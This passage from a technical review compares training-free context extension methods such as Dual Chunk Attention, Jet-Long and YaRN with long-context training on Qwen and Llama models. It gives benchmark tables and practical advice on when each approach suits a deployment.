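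The scores below are averages across seven kinds of long-context task, including recall, answering from retrieved passages, learning from examples and connecting scattered facts. The tasks come from HELMET and two other suites.

| Model | Method | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 54.7 | 47.4 | 34.1 | 21.0 |
| | Self-Extend | 55.2 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 27.8 |
| | Dual Chunk Attention | 54.7 | 47.7 | 39.4 | 31.8 |
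| | Trained | 56.0 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 56.8 | 50.0 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| | Dual Chunk Attention | 56.8 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 31.7 |
| | Trained | 57.2 | 52.1 | 49.3 | 44.0 |

Dual Chunk Attention and training give nearly equal results at 8K. At 128K, Dual Chunk Attention achieves a little over half of the gain from training for Qwen2.5-7B and about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B.

The gap between trained and training-free extension depends on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B at 128K, the trained model scored 76.4 on recall and Dual Chunk Attention scored 43.9. On learning a classification task from many examples, the scores were 87.4 and 82.4. Classification tolerates less precise use of the context, since the model can draw on many examples, while recall requires finding one exact item.

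Training also caused a loss inside the native window that the averages don't show. On chains of facts at 8K, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.6 to 47.4 and Qwen3-8B's from 52.8 to 43.4, while Dual Chunk Attention left both scores unchanged. At 64K, twice the native window, the original Qwen2.5-7B still scored higher on this task than the trained one, 41.8 to 31.4. At 128K, the trained model did better, scoring 38.6 to the original's 21.4. The loss is not universal, since the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved on fact chains at 8K after training.

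Choudhary and colleagues tested short tasks on eight benchmarks under 2,000 tokens. The 7B model given ordinary long-context training averaged 83.95, and the version trained with their router averaged 83.62. They conclude that training with the router doesn't degrade short-context performance, but they give no scores for the original model or the training-free methods, so the comparison shows only that their method does about as well as ordinary long-context training. The eight benchmarks include no arithmetic problems or programming, where other extended models lost the most.

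They describe the training data as a mix of long documents from public datasets and don't mention a share of short text. Freezing the feed-forward layers probably limited the damage. When they trained every layer of the 7B model instead, the short-context average was 82.75.

At the speed they report, training the 7B model on 25 billion tokens takes about 10,800 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. That is the compute needed for the extra nine points at 128K. Their router roughly halves it, with long-context scores close to those of ordinary training.

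### Newer methods and weaker evidence

Jet-Long is newer than both training-free methods in that comparison and often scores higher. On Llama-3-8B at 128K, sixteen times the native window, it scored 43.9 on RULER, compared with 31.9 for the best Self-Extend setting. On the post-trained Qwen3-8B at 128K, Jet-Long scored 68.9, Self-Extend 68.5 and Dual Chunk Attention 61.1. Training's lead over the best training-free method may therefore be smaller than Choudhary and colleagues found.

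How much smaller is unknown. Tang and colleagues compare only training-free methods, and they warn against drawing conclusions from scores that other papers report for different models and test procedures. They also have no results on MMLU-style tasks. However, Jet-Long leaves the model's calculation unchanged inside the native window, which is stronger evidence of stability on short inputs than a benchmark average would be.

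*An Evaluation of Context Length Extrapolation in Long Code via Positional Embeddings* (Ghosh, 2026) adds little evidence on this question. It tested inference-only methods on four older models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, asking each to complete programs in Python, C# or Java. ReRoPE, which keeps exact distances for nearby tokens and compresses the rest, usually produced the code most similar to the correct code. For Llama 2 in Python, it raised similarity from 12.2 to 22.8 out of 100. But the share of exactly correct completions was below 1% for every model and method, so none was much use for the task.

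The inputs averaged about 3,100 tokens, and at least three-quarters of them fit within the 4,096-token windows of two of the models, so the experiment hardly tests extension for those two. It also treats PagedAttention and FlashAttention as rival extension methods, but both are faster or more efficient ways to compute ordinary attention and should give nearly the same output. Llama 2's similarity score differed by almost eight points between them, which suggests that something else in the set-up varied. Ghosh did not test any models trained for longer contexts or any short tasks.

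### Training to a moderate window, then scaling

Many developers combine the two approaches by training the model to a moderate window, then multiplying that window by a small factor at inference. The training teaches the model to find and connect distant information, and the small factor keeps the change to the rotations mild.

*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a 16-billion-parameter model for Italian and other languages, compares YaRN extension with and without prior long-context training. The developers pretrained the model on sequences of 4,096 tokens (4K), then trained it further at 32,768 (32K) on a general mix of web, scientific and mathematical text. They used YaRN to extend both versions to 64K, with a factor of 16 for the 4K version and 2 for the 32K version. On RULER, the 4K version's scores fell sharply as inputs grew, and the 32K version scored substantially higher at every length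 from 4K to 64K.

Part of that advantage comes from the smaller factor, because YaRN's scaling also applies to short inputs. The developers call the trained version's results limited and think longer training would have helped. Their comparison did not include short tasks such as MMLU.

Tang and colleagues' results show how quickly performance falls as the factor grows. These are RULER scores with Jet-Long:

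| Model | Native window | At the native window | At twice the window | At four times the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8K | 91.4 | 87.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32K | 63.7 | 54.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32K | 77.5 | 74.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256K | 74.7 | 72.0 | 64.0 |

Doubling the window lowered RULER scores by three to nine points, and quadrupling it lowered them by nine to eighteen. Some of that drop would occur in any model, because RULER gets harder with length.

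Qwen3, trained at 32K and extended to 128K with a YaRN factor of 4, is the best-known example of the combined practice. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives RULER scores with that factor, measured with the models' step-by-step reasoning mode turned off:

| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.4 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 |
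| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.7 | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |

Between 32K and 128K, the smallest of these models loses almost 22 points and the largest fewer than five. A fourfold increase in length evidently lowers a large model's score much less. Scores were mostly lower with the reasoning mode on. The report has no matching scores with YaRN off, so we can't tell from the table how the YaRN scaling factor affected scores at 4K.

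Qwen3.5's extension is similar but starts from a much longer window, going from 262,144 tokens to about one million. Tang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same native window, suggest what to expect from an extension of that size. At 512K, twice the native window, fixed YaRN scored 59.8, below the unextended model's 67.2, while Jet-Long scored 72.0. At 1 million, four times the native window, fixed YaRN scored 57.7, far above the unextended model's 26.8, and Jet-Long scored 64.0. These results are a reason to try the model without YaRN first on a 400,000-token input.

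Training-free extension doesn't always help, even at the longest lengths. *MMLongBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, tests YaRN with a factor of 4 on Qwen2.5-VL, which has a 32K window. Only the 3B model improved substantially, while the 32B and 72B models changed little. *MMLongBench* also warns that YaRN may hurt performance on shorter inputs.

Further training can improve results at the context lengths that scaling adds. *LoongRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason over long inputs, and reports RULER scores with YaRN turned on only at 64K and 128K. After this training, the model's score rose from 89.5 to 91.4 at 32K, from 81.8 to 86.2 at 64K and from 69.4 to 76.8 at 128K, while its score at 4K stayed at about 95.

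*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with a smaller YaRN factor sometimes work well with a larger one at inference. The researchers found this surprising and claim it only for certain cases, so a developer would have to test each combination of factors.

A cautious alternative is to train briefly for the last step as well. Qiao and colleagues trained models for different lengths of time at 32K, then trained each on the same 2.1 billion tokens at 128K with a RoPE base ten times larger. Models with more training at 32K generally scored higher on RULER at 128K, especially at finding planted facts. So long-context skill learned at a moderate window carries over to a longer one, at least when some training follows. Qiao and colleagues did not test the same models with scaling alone.

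### Which approach suits which use

For a model that handles mostly short inputs, the safest choice is to leave the weights unchanged and use the original rotations up to the native window. An operator can do this by turning YaRN off or using a method that adjusts to the input length. Long-context training offers little benefit on short inputs and could weaken the arithmetic, coding and instruction-following skills that the model's users rely on.

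Occasional inputs of up to about twice the native window don't justify a training run, because Jet-Long or Dynamic NTK can handle them with modest losses on the larger models tested. At four times the window, the outcome depends more on the model's size and the task. A model may still summarise a report's general argument but fail to find one clause among many similar ones, so it helps to test the intended task. Choosing a released model with a longer native window is often simpler than extending a shorter window.

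A service that constantly processes long inputs has good reason to train, or to start from a model already trained at that length, because the gains at 128K are large and the cost of training is spread over many requests. It should include short text in the training data, consider training only the attention layers, and compare short-task scores with the original model's before release. It should also test reasoning on medium-length inputs, because the trained Qwen models scored lower on fact chains at 8K even though their overall average rose. A small scale factor can then handle the few inputs that exceed the trained window.
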